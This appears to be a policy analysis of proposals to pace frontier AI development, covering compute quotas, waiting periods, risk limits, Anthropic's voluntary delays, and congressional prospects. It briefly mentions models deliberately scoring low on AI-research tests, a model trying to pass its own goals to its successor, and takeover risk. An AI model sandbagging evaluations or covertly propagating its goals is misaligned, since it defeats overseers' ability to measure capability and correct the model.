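A model's release is public, and testers can buy access to the model. But if engineers used a new model on day 20 of a 60-day wait to redesign its successor's training, nobody outside the company would see it. A regulator would need to know when the model finished training, whether it was significantly more capable than the last one, and what the company's staff and automated systems had used it for.

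AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* works through these measurements for several possible rules. Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing to serve customers. A longer-term rule might require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could then use only 5,000 to improve its models. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers were real and that the company wasn't training on their data or buying AI-generated data from outside.

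Safety research is harder to check because many experiments improve both safety and capabilities. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

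Another option, similar to Amodei's speed limit but much stricter, would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This wouldn't change much if AI speeds up research only a little, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming should have less reason to oppose it. The public would probably also get new models before companies used them in their own research, which would give society earlier warning. But enforcement would be harder, because a rival company could buy access to a new model and use it to improve its own. A statute would have to bind these customers too, and the developer would have to watch for them.

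| Rule | What auditors would have to establish | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of computing for customers | What the chips are running, and for whom | Training on customers' data or on data bought outside |
| Minimum share for published safety research | That the company has published the work | Hiding useful results under the permitted exceptions |
| Minimum age of models used in AI research | When training ended, and which tasks count as AI research | Labeling research on capabilities as something else |
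| Maximum level of risk | The chance of catastrophe over a coming period | Pressing the assessors for a lower estimate |

The government would need a good measure of capability to know whether any rule was working. AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many benchmarks, including some private ones that companies can't prepare for. A company might still train its models to do badly on tests of AI research. Auditors could retrain a model on such tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use AI systems to search the company's records for signs that it lowered the scores deliberately.

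This would be a lot of work for the government's current staff. Ten embedded evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $17.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, more than CAISI's whole 2026 budget. The companies or a common fund could pay instead, but the government would still need people who understand the evaluators' reports.

The fourth and most ambitious option is a maximum level of risk. Several outside bodies would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to disaster, and the government would average their estimates. AI Futures Project uses a limit of about 1% a month for each company. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42). The group calls such a limit enormously high and proposes it only because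 it assumes that racing at full speed would be worse, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. These numbers are examples, and other experts would choose very different ones.

A risk limit has advantages over a limit on computing. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor should stop using that model, and slowing down research wouldn't achieve this. Similarly, Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. But risk estimates are subjective, so companies can lobby the assessors, and a government can use the estimates against a company it dislikes. A minimum share of computing applies equally to everyone, and violations are easier to prove.

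In its reply to the November essay, the AI Futures Project recommends limiting research computing for now rather than setting the kind of thresholds Amodei wants. It has the better argument about the near future, given that officials removed Anthropic's models from the market in June without publishing their evidence. A waiting period would also leave somewhat less to officials' judgment, because the law fixes its length. But an agency would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

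### What one company can achieve

Anthropic has begun to follow a version of these principles voluntarily. According to Parekh, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Its safety and security teams can still use the model during that time. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. He calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

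The company also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted this. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

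Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. An important reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

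The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The group estimates that it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five. These are medians from wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

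So Anthropic could lose much of its lead by delaying training, while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic itself has said that a pause by one company wouldn't achieve much. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats the company's remark, taken from another newsletter, that "It would change who the front-runner is". The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei accepts the policy implication, writing that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

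The six-week delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, even if AI research reaches every milestone on schedule. The voluntary steps also let the company find out how a waiting period works before Congress has to write one. But nobody can force Anthropic to keep them up, and its new shareholders may eventually lose patience, although the stock rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

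OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. In an essay published a few hours after Amodei's, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh points out that they proposed no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement. Two companies acting together would slow frontier development more than one would, but either could resume training whenever it thought the other was about to.

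### Critics on both sides

Leading rivals welcomed the September essay within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed and President Trump called it a hoax. Conservatives were no more receptive to the follow-up. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, Terry (2026) says Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Karpf accepts much of the diagnosis but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf's argument is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to design the rules, but it doesn't count against having them.

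Many AI safety advocates think Amodei asks for too little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes growing criticism from a community that Anthropic once considered its closest ally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum for the states and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. But Mowshowitz finds even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that encouraging rivals to copy them justifies staying in the race.

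The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about China. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would protect America's lead with export controls, limits on China's remote access to data centers, and stronger security. The group wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If safety research needs many years, as the group believes, a year's head start is far too short and an agreement with China is probably essential. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, domestic rules might do much of what is needed.

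### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority and that comprehensive legislation was in preparation. Democratic control improves the chances of a hearing for Amodei's principles much more than the chances of a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction.

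In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light rules and welcomes this. Of the five principles, embedded evaluators may have the best chance under those conditions, since Amodei says the White House's own accord with AI companies recommended similar steps. The speed limit is much less likely to become law, because the president would have to sign it and he doesn't think AI development needs slowing.

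State law could be another obstacle. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states "should be free to go further in most areas". *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress rather than the states must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. This argument is strongest for the speed limit, since one state's waiting period could slow research for the whole country. Republicans whose votes the bill needs may insist on preempting state law anyway.

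Democrats have their own reason to hesitate, because until January 2029 officials whom President Trump could fire would hold any power to stop training runs. One federal court has already found that this administration retaliated against Anthropic. Officials would have less discretion under a law that fixed the length of the waiting period and gave outside evaluators the right to publish than under one that let officials decide which models were safe enough to train.

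Even if a bill passed, it might take effect late. If Congress passed one in July 2027 and allowed 180 days for the detailed rules, as the FRONTIER Act does for safety frameworks, the first compulsory waiting period would begin in January 2028. The AI Futures Project's members want aggressive pacing to start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.
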